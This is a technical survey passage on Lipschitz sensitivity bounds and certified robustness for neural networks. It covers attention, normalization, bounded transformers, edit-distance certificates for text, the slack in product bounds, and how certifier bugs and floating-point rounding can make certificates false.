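Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. An attention layer updates each token by taking a weighted average of "value" vectors, one from each token in the sequence. To find the weights, it computes the dot product of a "query" vector from the token being updated and a "key" vector from every token, then applies softmax. Queries, keys and values all come from the same input, so the layer multiplies the input by functions of itself.

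Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no finite sensitivity for any of the usual metrics. Their argument is easiest to follow when every token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. Take the tokens 0, s and −s. The first token's dot products are all 0, so the three weights are equal and its output is 0. Now raise the first token to 0.01:

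- With s = 10, the dot products with the other two tokens become 0.1 and −0.1. The weights shift slightly towards 10, and the output rises to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the input.
- With s = 100, the dot products become 1 and −1, and the output rises to about 57.5, or 5,750 times the change.

In general, the slope for a token at zero is 1/N plus a multiple of the variance of the N tokens. The variance can be arbitrarily large, so the slope can be too.

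Luo and colleagues review several local bounds for attention, which hold when the input stays inside a ball and grow with the sequence length and the size of the input. In the example, doubling s roughly quadruples the slope. Kim and colleagues note that clipping the inputs is awkward in a deep network, because each attention layer receives values from a different range. Passing the inputs through a sigmoid would give every layer the same range, but a sigmoid is nearly flat for large inputs, which can stall training.

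### Attention based on distances or angles

Kim and colleagues instead replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between the query and the key. In the example with s = 10, this gives the two distant tokens almost no weight and reduces the slope from 67 to about 1. The layer has a finite bound only if queries and keys use the same weight matrix.

The bound still grows with the number of tokens, N. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional heads and all weight norms equal to 1, it is about 11.5 for 100 tokens and 18.7 for 1,000 under L-infinity distance. Under L2 distance it has an extra factor of √N, which raises those values to about 115 and 590. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether that factor is necessary.

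In a two-layer character-level language model trained with a fixed learning rate, distance-based attention had a test loss of 1.168, compared with 1.061 for dot products. The difference disappeared with more layers, where the best losses were 1.008 for distance-based attention and 1.017 for dot products. The dot-product model failed to train beyond 10 layers, while the distance-based model trained with 18. Dividing each distance-based attention layer by its bound, to make it 1-sensitive, raised the best loss to 1.029. So this repair reduces accuracy only slightly, at least in small models.

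*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses cosine attention, which first scales every query, key and value to a length of about 1, so large tokens can no longer make the attention weights change quickly. But this scaling divides each vector by its length, which can be close to zero, so the formula adds a small constant ε under the square root. The resulting bound is proportional to 1/√ε and grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 50 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁶ and all other constants equal to 1, the L2 bound is about 5.1 million.

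### Layer normalization

Layer normalization is also very sensitive when its denominator is small. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. For a token with two entries, the result is always (1, −1) or (−1, 1), depending on which entry is larger, so the layer acts as a threshold. Changing the token from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001) moves the input by an L2 distance of 0.0014 and the output by 2.8.

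Qi and colleagues conclude that layer normalization has no finite sensitivity bound, while Kim and colleagues prove that it has one. The results differ because Kim and colleagues use a formula that adds ε to the variance before taking the square root, as most software does. Without learned rescaling, this version's L2 sensitivity is 1/√ε, or about 316 when ε = 10⁻⁵. Kim and colleagues' L-infinity bound, which they describe as loose, is larger by a factor of nearly D, the number of entries in the token.

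Many ordinary transformers normalize each token just before every attention layer, which limits the size of the layer's input. If the normalization uses a positive ε and the sequence length has a maximum, such a transformer has a finite global bound even though it uses dot products. But the bound is too large to be useful. In a network of 24 blocks with two normalizations each, the normalizations alone contribute a factor of about 10¹²⁰.

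Qi and colleagues' fix, CenterNorm, subtracts the mean and skips the division. Its sensitivity is D/(D − 1), which is close to 1 for large D. But it no longer brings large and small tokens to the same scale.

### What bounded transformers have achieved

LipsFormer combines CenterNorm and cosine attention with residual blocks of the form x + α · f(x), where α is small. If the network has M blocks, α = 1/M, and each f is at most κ-sensitive, the bound for the whole network is (1 + κ/M)^M, which is at most e^κ. For κ = 1, e^κ is about 2.7, but for a κ in the millions, as in the example of cosine attention, it has more than 400,000 digits.

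On ImageNet, LipsFormer reached 83.5% accuracy with 24 million parameters, compared with 82.7% for the network it was based on. It also trained without the usual warm-up period, in which the learning rate starts low and gradually rises. When Qi and colleagues put layer normalization or dot-product attention back in, training failed.

These results show that the repairs need not reduce accuracy, but they don't provide a robustness guarantee. Qi and colleagues wanted stable training, so they limited the weights only at the start of training and certified no images. Their experiments also began with α = 0.2, whereas the theorem would require at most 0.04 for the smallest network, which has 25 blocks.

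Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the weights throughout training. They removed layer normalization and kept dot-product attention, but divided the dot products by the dimension d instead of its square root. Large and colleagues had proved that this version is 1-sensitive if its inputs have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. For larger inputs, Newhouse and colleagues followed the rule for composing local bounds. They computed an upper limit on the size of the values in each layer and used it to bound the layer's sensitivity.

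They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. The norm limit applies to each weight matrix.

| Model | Norm limit | Training tokens | Global bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 0.7 billion | none computed | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | none | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% |
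| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

LipsFormer's figure may not hold for its published code, because Newhouse and colleagues say the code may set ε to 0, which would remove the bound. On a much easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Transformers can therefore be given a finite bound, but combining a small bound with good accuracy in the same model remains an unsolved problem, at least for ordinary text.

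### Choosing a distance for text

Even a bound of 10 is not very informative about changes to a text, because Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the token that differs most. Each token's vector has a size of at most 1, so replacing one token can move the input by up to 2, and replacing all of them can't move it any further. The bound therefore allows the same change in the output for a single typo as for an entirely different text.

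A common alternative is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. For example, "cat" and "cart" are 1 apart. Because different texts are always at least 1 apart, jumps in the output no longer rule out a finite bound. If we count two different labels as 1 apart, every text classifier is 1-sensitive. But that bound allows the label to change after any edit, so certification still needs a bound on the scores.

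*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives a finite bound for convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. Edit distance applies only to strings, but the layers pass on sequences of vectors, so the paper compares those sequences using the ERP distance. This is the smallest total over all ways of matching two sequences, where inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

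Their method, LipsLev, multiplies these factors:

1. For the table that turns characters into vectors, the factor is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater. This covers the worst single edit.
2. For each convolution, it is the sum of the norms of the kernel's slices. A kernel three characters wide uses every character three times, so the sensitivities add, as they do in Fuzz.
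3. ReLU and the final sum over all positions each contribute a factor of 1.
4. For the last layer, it is the norm of the difference between the two labels' weights.

The certified radius is the margin divided by this product, rounded down to a whole number of edits. If the product is 1 and the margin is 2.6, the radius is 2, so two or fewer edits cannot change the label.

Interval analysis works poorly for this problem. If any character can change, the smallest box around the possible inputs contains every text of the same length, and a box can't represent insertions. One earlier method avoids the oversized box by running part of the network on every possible edited text, which can take tens of thousands of runs. LipsLev takes a single run and was four to seven orders of magnitude faster.

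On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted into four equally common topics, LipsLev's certified robust accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. These are the first deterministic certificates for more than one edit, but they are weak, since a classifier that always gave the same topic would score 25% for any number of edits. The method covers only convolutional networks, not transformers. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives edit-distance certificates for a classifier smoothed with noise.

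### Does a small edit keep the meaning?

Edit distance suits typos and many attacks, because attackers often make only a few edits so that readers won't notice. But it is a poor measure of difference in meaning. One edit turns "The drug is now safe" into "The drug is not safe", or "pay $100" into "pay $900". "I loved the film" and "What a great movie" are many edits apart, though they mean nearly the same thing.

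Changing a single character rarely changes the topic of a news article, so a certificate for one edit is reasonable for topic classification. But a system that judges whether a drug is safe must give the two sentences above different answers, so no classifier, however well trained, can get both right and also certify both for one edit. Other methods certify only replacements from a list of synonyms, which preserves meaning better but doesn't cover typos, insertions or any synonym missing from the list.

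### Distances between properties

Abstract Lipschitz continuity, which Campion and colleagues introduced, lets the user say which differences matter. The user chooses a property η of the inputs and a property ρ of the outputs, and the condition becomes

distance(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k · distance(η(x), η(y)).

In the malware example, η is the number of times each byte occurs in a file, and ρ is the bracket of width 10 that contains the detector's count. The files "ab" and "ba" are two edits apart but have the same byte counts, so their distance under η is 0 and the detector must put them in the same bracket. Ordinary Lipschitz continuity with edit distance would let reordering change the result. The detector satisfies the new condition with k = 10, because one edit can raise the count from 9 to 10 and move the bracket by 10.

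A badly chosen property can leave a function with no finite k. If η were the file's length, "aaaaaaaaaa" and "bbbbbbbbbb" would be at distance 0, but a detector that counts the letter "a" would put them in different brackets.

The output property ρ can also be defined to leave out changes that don't matter. Suppose a classifier switches between two breeds of dog after a tiny change to a photograph. If ρ records only the kind of animal, the two answers are at distance 0. Scores are still needed, because the answer still jumps between "dog" and "cat". Requiring k = 0 would rule out any change of animal between images a finite distance apart. Under L2 distance, that covers every pair of images, so the classifier would have to give the same animal for all of them.

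Campion and colleagues acknowledge that building the properties into the distances would give the same condition under the ordinary definition. Keeping them separate lets one combine any property with any distance and prove bounds from a program's text. Their distances need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality. The product rule for chains holds without the triangle inequality, provided the properties match, but the proof of Fuzz's application rule depends on it.

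For text, η would ideally be the meaning, so that paraphrases are at distance 0. But no known program can reliably compute meaning, so nobody could check the condition. Simpler properties can still be useful where text enters a program. Campion and colleagues consider a database query that looks up a user by a number typed into a form. A normal entry contains no logical operators and returns at most one row. An attacker can type "3 OR 1 = 1", which contains one operator and returns the whole table. If η counts the operators and ρ counts the rows, treating 0 and 1 rows as the same, then k would have to be nearly a million for a table of a million users. If the program always treated the entry as plain text, it would return at most one row, so k could be 0.

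## How far the bounds exceed measured behaviour

A finite bound can still be too large to be useful. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the product bound for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with the steepest slope found at 200,000 ImageNet pictures. The bound was about 10⁴⁰ times larger. The network's true sensitivity lies between these two numbers, and researchers disagree about where.

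### Where the slack comes from

One cause is that layers stretch different directions, as in the three-stage pipeline of the first section. If one layer multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 10 and the vertical one by 0.1, and the next does the reverse, the product bound is 100. But the two layers together leave every point where it was, so the true sensitivity is 1.

Another is cancellation. The typing rules give x − 0.9x a sensitivity of 1.9, although the expression equals 0.1x.

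Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, add three more causes:

- **Dead neurons.** If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), the product bound from x to z is a million. But y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true sensitivity is 0.
- **Biases.** Add up ten copies of tanh, an S-shaped function whose steepest slope is 1. If all ten have the same bias, they are steep at the same input and the sum has a slope of 10 there. If the biases are far apart, the slope never rises much above 1. The product bound is 10 in both cases, and LipSDP can't distinguish them either, because it ignores biases.
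- **Scaling.** Dividing a ReLU's incoming weights by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. In a layer with two neurons and all norms equal to 1, doing this to one neuron raises the product bound from 1 to 100.

Scaling is the easiest of these to fix. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues searched for the scaling that gives the smallest product bound. The search took 31 seconds and lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94. *ECLipsE*, which analyses the layers together, took almost five minutes to reach 17.88, so better scaling alone closed more than half of the gap between the original product bound and the *ECLipsE* bound.

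A bound can also be correct but reflect behaviour on inputs that never occur. If x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, then 1000 · ReLU(x − 2) is always 0. Its global sensitivity is still 1,000, because its slope is 1,000 for x > 2, so only a local bound can be tighter.

### Upper and lower estimates side by side

The comparison between bounds and measured behaviour goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who published adversarial examples for AlexNet and upper bounds on each layer's Lipschitz constant in the same paper. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Szegedy and colleagues noted that instability could appear as early as the first layer.

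AlexNet's adversarial examples don't require a sensitivity anywhere near 793,000, the product of its layer bounds. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the average distortion that caused a misclassification is an L2 distance of about 2.5. If the top score initially led by 10, losing that lead over a distance of 2.5 takes a sensitivity of only 10 / (√2 × 2.5), or about 2.8.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the true sensitivity. The operator norm of the Jacobian at any single input is also a lower bound, because it is the steepest slope there. Khromov and Singh computed this norm for many training images and took the largest. Doing so for all of ImageNet would take almost as much computation as training the network, so they used a sample.

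They tested the approach on a classifier with only two inputs, where a million points cover the whole region densely.

| Estimate for the two-input classifier | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest slope at the training points | 135.8 |
| Largest slope at a million points across the region | 144.2 |
| Product bound | 389.1 |

The lower estimate was much closer than the product bound to the value found by the dense search. Khromov and Singh attribute this to the training points lying close to the decision boundary, where the scores change fastest.

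To find steeper points in larger networks, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest slopes in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and blended them into a million new ones. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two. For a CIFAR-10 network, adversarial examples raised the lower estimate only slightly. Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower estimate describes behaviour on and around realistic data much better than the product bound does. This is plausible, but the tests reveal little about the steepest point in the whole input space, because a million points can't cover a space with thousands of dimensions. For an image of 784 pixels, even a grid with two values per pixel has about 10²³⁶ points.

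Large bounds can still help to compare networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes local bounds for an ordinary network and one trained for robustness. The robustness-trained network had smaller bounds, and attacks on it succeeded less often at every perturbation size tested, from 1/256 to 1/2 in L2 distance.

Lower estimates can also expose mistakes in a bound. *LipSSM* (2026) presents a network for sequences with a proved sensitivity of at most 1. Its experiments adjusted both the inputs and the weights to make the Jacobian's norm as large as possible. The norm stayed below 1 in every configuration, which doesn't prove the theorem, but a value above 1 would have revealed an error in the proof or the code.

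### Why a failed attack gives no guarantee

Suppose a function has a slope of 1 everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.5001, where it rises by an extra 1. Its slope there is about 10,000. A test that measures the slope at 1,000 random points between 0 and 1 has about a 90% chance of missing this interval and measuring a sensitivity of 1.

Random tests are even less informative for images. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to handwritten digits, and one small network misclassified only 5% of them. Adversarial changes about a fifth as large made the same network misclassify every digit. Gradient-based attacks are a far better search method than random noise, but they can also miss the worst case. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence withstands the known attacks and then fails against a stronger or better-tuned one.

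Overestimating L makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, while underestimating it can make the certificate false, because the radius is the margin divided by √2 L. Suppose the margin is 1.2, the largest slope anyone has found is 2 and the proved bound is 30. Using 30 gives a radius of 0.028, which is safe but perhaps much too small. Using 2 gives 0.42, which could be false. If an attack changes the label at a distance of 0.3, the largest safe radius lies between 0.028 and 0.3. Proving a tighter bound would raise the lower end of this range, and finding a closer attack would reduce the upper end.

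*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalizes the network during training for stretching the distance between sampled pairs of nearby images by more than a chosen factor L. Some violations remained for every L up to 0.224. The stretch measured on such pairs is only a lower bound on the network's sensitivity, so the paper presents its robustness results as empirical and its radius as uncertified.

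### Transformers trained under a bound

The largest published bounds come from Newhouse and colleagues, who compared seven ways of limiting the norm of each weight matrix during training. The table shows how each method would treat a matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 0.5 if the limit were 1.

| Method | Effect on 3, 2 and 0.5 | Kept its limit in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 1% | 2.97, 1.98 and 0.495 | yes |
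| Spectral weight decay of 1% | 2.97, 2 and 0.5 | sets no limit in advance |
| Spectral normalization | 1, 0.67 and 0.17 | yes |
| Stiefel projection | 1, 1 and 1 | yes |
| Spectral hammer | 1, 2 and 0.5 | no |
| Spectral soft cap | gradually towards 1, 1 and 0.5 | yes |
| Spectral hard cap | about 1, 1 and 0.5 | yes |

The last column is for small image classifiers trained with Muon, a recent optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). Muon's updates have an operator norm no larger than the learning rate η. If a matrix has norm w and the weight decay is λ, each step shrinks the norm by ληw and then adds at most η, so the norm can't grow beyond 1/λ. A weight decay of 0.1 therefore keeps it at or below 10. The more common optimizer AdamW puts no such limit on its updates.

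Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers to compare the optimizers. On both tasks, Muon achieved a lower loss and a smaller bound than AdamW. In the image experiments with Muon, only spectral normalization and the two caps came within one percentage point of the baseline's accuracy.

Two of the image classifiers were about 45% accurate on CIFAR-10, but the one trained using Muon with the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained using AdamW with weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use root-mean-square distance and, for 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, correspond to L2 bounds of about 0.87 and 435. Attacks on 2,000 test images needed larger changes to fool the Muon network, so the network with the lower bound was also more robust. The bounds differ by a factor of about 500, but the attacks don't establish that the networks'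 true sensitivities differ by that much.

The results for transformers with 145 million parameters are much less encouraging. The last column gives the largest activation (a value the network computes internally) in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Norm limit | Method | Global bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
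| 8 | spectral hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 8 | spectral soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8 | spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16 | spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ matched the ordinary transformer's accuracy, but its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that their model operates far from the worst case.

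Small activations don't prove low sensitivity, since sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1 but has a slope of 1,000 at zero. But they do show where much of the slack in the bound comes from. An attention layer's bound grows with the square of the largest activations that could reach it, and the limit on those activations grows with every layer. By the last attention layer, the limit from the published formulas is roughly 10²⁰. Replacing it with the observed 160 would make the overall bound's exponent much smaller, but the result would no longer be proven for all inputs. Even then, the product of the layers' bounds would be more than 10⁵⁰.

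The bound of 10 needs a minor correction. Newhouse and colleagues divide the activation function GELU by 1.1289 to make it 1-sensitive, but then divide by 1.1289 again in their formula for the surrounding block. Removing the second division would raise the bound by about 6%. Spectral normalization also let the weights exceed their limit by around 10%, so a valid bound has to use the measured norms.

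The size of the bound depends on both depth and the difficulty of the task. The Shakespeare model with a bound below 2 had only three blocks. It reached a lower loss than a larger published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On internet text, the ordinary design trained well, but training failed when Newhouse and colleagues removed its normalization layers without limiting the weights. The weight limits thus helped to stabilize training even where the bound was far too large to certify anything.

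### Why training under the bound shrinks the gap

Suppose the first of the two layers from the start of this section multiplies the coordinates by a and 1/a, and the second multiplies them by 1/a and a. As a falls from 10 to 2 to 1, the product bound falls from 100 to 4 to 1, but the network still computes the same function. Training can therefore remove this slack without making any prediction worse.

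Kuang and colleagues prove a general version for chains of square matrices whose product leaves every input unchanged. The smallest possible product bound is 1, which matches the product's true sensitivity, and a chain reaches it only if each matrix stretches all directions equally. They argue that large networks with activations similarly have many weight settings that compute nearly the same function. Ordinary training does not specifically favour the settings with small norms, but adding a penalty on the product bound does.

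The training method adds the product bound, multiplied by a number μ, to the loss. It regularly adjusts μ in proportion to how far the bound is from its target, so μ doubles if the bound is 40 and the target is 20. The method also replaces ReLU with a function that turns each number v into the pair (cos v, sin v). As v changes, this pair moves around a circle at the same speed, so the activation never flattens a small change to zero.

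On handwritten digits, this method had the lowest training loss at seven of ten target bounds between 10 and 100. The other methods included four designs based on tighter analysis than the product bound. But test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method, and the paper doesn't compare certified accuracy. The experiment shows that a product bound can be a good training constraint, but not that it gives a good estimate for a network that someone else has already trained.

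Training a network under the bound doesn't always close the gap. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced GloRo, compares upper bounds with lower estimates found by 7,500 steps of optimization. For networks trained under the bound, the two were fairly close on MNIST but further apart on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Some of the difference may come from the lower estimates being too low, since the search is harder when a network has more inputs.

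Limiting a loose bound can also force the true sensitivity well below the level that the task requires. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) reduces this problem by using a local bound during training. Its activation functions have adjustable thresholds that encourage neurons to stay either on or off throughout the region around each image, which tightens the local bound.

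### Coarse methods or sensitive networks?

Random networks give the clearest evidence that the method is too coarse. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with one output whose weights have random starting values of the kind used before training. For d inputs and L hidden layers, they proved that the true L2 sensitivity is, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

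√(d · (1 + ln L)).

Going from one hidden layer to 50 multiplies the value of this formula by only about 2.2. A typical random weight matrix of this kind has an operator norm of about 2.8, so the 49 extra layers multiply the product bound by about 10²², and almost all of that growth is slack. The theorem assumes that the networks have no biases and that their width grows with at least the sixth power of their depth, which makes them far wider than practical networks. With biases, the proved upper limit grows roughly with the square root of the depth, still much more slowly than the product bound.

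However, training makes networks more sensitive. In one of Khromov and Singh's experiments with small networks, the lower estimate grew 63-fold during training. Dirksen and colleagues also cite Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that a network that fits its training data exactly must have a large L2 sensitivity unless it has many more parameters than training examples. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fit the data only approximately.

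Direct measurements show that the sensitivity of ordinary networks is also a real problem. In a plot by Brau and colleagues, the margin of a ResNet-56 falls from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07 from one CIFAR-10 image. The sensitivity of the scores near that image must therefore be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 103. No method of analysis could certify this network beyond a distance of about 0.07 there. A 1-sensitive network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

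Coarse bounding methods are the more likely reason that bounds exceed measured sensitivity by factors such as 10⁴⁰, although nobody has ruled out a very steep region that every search has missed. But even exact bounds would give ordinary networks small certified radii, because real adversarial examples lie close to their inputs. Larger radii require changing the network, either by training it to be less sensitive or by smoothing it with noise.

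## Whether composition stays sound in running code

Metric preservation, the theorem behind every bound that a sensitivity type system derives, assumes correct signatures and exact arithmetic. Running code can break both assumptions. The program that computes a layer's norm may return too small a number, and computers round most results. In either case, a certificate can be false even though its proof is correct.

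### Norms that come out too small

For L2 distance, a layer's signature is usually the operator norm of its weight matrix M. The standard way to compute it is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by MᵀM and then measures how much M stretches the result. Each multiplication brings the vector closer to the direction that M stretches most. Because the norm is the largest stretch in any direction, the estimates approach it from below, and a program that stops early understates it.

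Gram iteration approaches the operator norm of a matrix M from above. It replaces M with MᵀM several times, squaring the operator norm each time. It then computes the Frobenius norm of the result, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the operator norm. Taking one square root for each repetition gives an upper bound on the operator norm of the original matrix.

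For example, take a matrix that triples the horizontal coordinate and doubles the vertical one, so that its norm is 3:

| Repetitions | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

If power iteration starts from (0, 1), its estimate stays at 2 forever. Small underestimates also compound. If a program understates the norm of each of 50 layers by 1%, the product bound is about 40% too small and the certified radius is 65% too large.

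### A certifier with a proof

Tobler, Syeda and Murray examined the certification code of GloRo, the training method with a "not certified" class, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They found three flaws, the worst in its power iteration. To rescale the vector to length 1 after each step, the code divides it by its length plus 0.000000001, a number added to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are so small that the length is well below this number, each division leaves the vector much shorter than 1, and the code can return a norm that is far too small.

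To exploit the flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This changes neither the network's answers nor the true product of the norms. GloRo's code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius changed the network's label for 8,682 of the certified images. This failure came entirely from the rescaling, not from stopping early.

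The second flaw concerns ties. If all the scores are equal, the margin and the true certified radius are both zero, but the code certified such outputs at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces a tie. The third flaw is rounding. For weights around 10⁻³⁸, the computed sensitivity was exactly 0, so the code again certified every output at any radius.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a specification. Their specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the radius changes the label. The program uses Gram iteration and stores every number as an exact fraction. To keep the fractions short, it truncates them to 16 decimal places and adds the resulting error to the bound.

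On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, almost the same as the 95.76% certified by GloRo's own code. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the images were robust at that radius. The main drawback was the time needed to compute the norms, which was 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, although each network needs this only once. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its specification describes a network that computes with exact real numbers.

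### Rounding makes a network jump

In practice, neural networks compute with floating-point numbers. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The processor rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number in the format.

Rounding works like a threshold, so a tiny change in input can make the output jump. A program that adds 1 to its input x is 1-sensitive in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, 1 + x rounds to 1 if x is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. If x is the next larger number, only 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ away, the result is about 1.00000012. The distance between the outputs is about 17 million times the distance between the inputs. Murray (2026) concludes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a network running in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, since nearly identical inputs can round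 to outputs a full step apart.

These jumps are tiny and product bounds are usually loose, so the slack might cover them. Murray tested this on the verified certifier with three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, a search quickly found 30 pairs of inputs that refuted a certificate, but at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, a search over ordinary images with 8-bit pixels found no false certificates.

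An attacker who controls the weights can change this. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel, and adding a constant doesn't affect the norms. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the sums lose their finer digits and the subtraction can't restore them.

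The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of its certificates). A real-arithmetic certifier therefore seems adequate for networks that a team has trained itself, but not for networks from an untrusted source.

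### How errors compose

Since a running network has no useful sensitivity of its own, a guarantee has to combine the exact network's sensitivity with a separate limit on the rounding error. Let F and G be programs that compute the functions f and g with errors of at most e₁ and e₂, and let g be L-sensitive. By the triangle inequality,

distance(G(F(x)), g(f(x))) ≤ distance(G(F(x)), g(F(x))) + distance(g(F(x)), g(f(x)))

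≤ e₂ + L · e₁.

The first term compares G with g on the same input, so it is at most e₂. The second term is the first program's error after g has stretched it. The argument uses only the sensitivity of the exact function g, so the jumps in G don't affect it.

Suppose each stage of the pipeline with sensitivities 2, 3 and 0.5 adds an error of at most 0.01. The total error is at most 0.01 after the first stage, 3 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 after the second and 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.03 after the third. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the exact outputs are at most 3d apart. Each computed output is within 0.03 of the exact one, so the computed outputs are at most 3d + 0.06 apart.

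Errors grow slowly if every layer is 1-sensitive. If each of 50 such layers introduces an error of 0.001, the total error is at most 0.05. If the layers were 2-sensitive, the bound would be about 10¹².

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray applies this rule layer by layer to bound the rounding error in the gap between two scores. Let E be the bound at the original image and E′ the bound at any image within distance r of it. If the exact gap is L-sensitive, then for every image within r,

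new computed gap ≥ old computed gap − E − L · r − E′.

The proof first relates the computed gap to the exact gap at the original image, then uses the sensitivity to bound the exact gap at the new image, and finally relates that to the computed gap there. The certificate holds if the right-hand side is positive for every rival label. For example, with a gap of 1.2, L = 3 and r = 0.3, the slack is 1.2 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the certificate holds if E + E′ is 0.1 but not if it is 0.4.

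A layer with n inputs adds a rounding error of at most about n · u times the length of its input vector times the norm of the matrix of absolute weights, where u is the largest relative error of one operation (2⁻²⁴ for the 32-bit format). The method therefore also has to bound the length of each layer's input vector over the whole region. It uses the same bounds to check that no number overflows, or exceeds the largest value the format can hold.

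These are the shares of test inputs certified by each method. HIGGS is a physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
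| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The method withdraws every certificate that it can no longer prove, so some of the withdrawn certificates may have been true. It rejected every known false certificate, and it certified nothing at the standard radii for the networks with the added millions.

The CIFAR-10 network lost far more certificates than the 62-class EMNIST network, although both have the same hidden layers. The rounding limit grows with the length of the input vector, which averages about 29 for CIFAR-10, or 207 times the radius, compared with only 35 times the radius for EMNIST. The last column shows how many certificates a developer can recover before deployment by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit run gives much tighter limits on the rounding error at the original image and on the size of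 each layer's values.

Rounding can affect whole-network analysis more. Murray compared the method with ERAN, a tool that tracks a range of possible values for every neuron. Assuming exact arithmetic, ERAN's certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.26%, compared with 35.95% for Murray's method. With a rounding allowance that was still too generous, ERAN fell to 3.00%, while Murray's method with measurements kept 27.52%. ERAN adds a rounding allowance for every multiplication, and these accumulate through the network's depth and width. The comparison also favours ERAN because its certificates cover a smaller set of changes.

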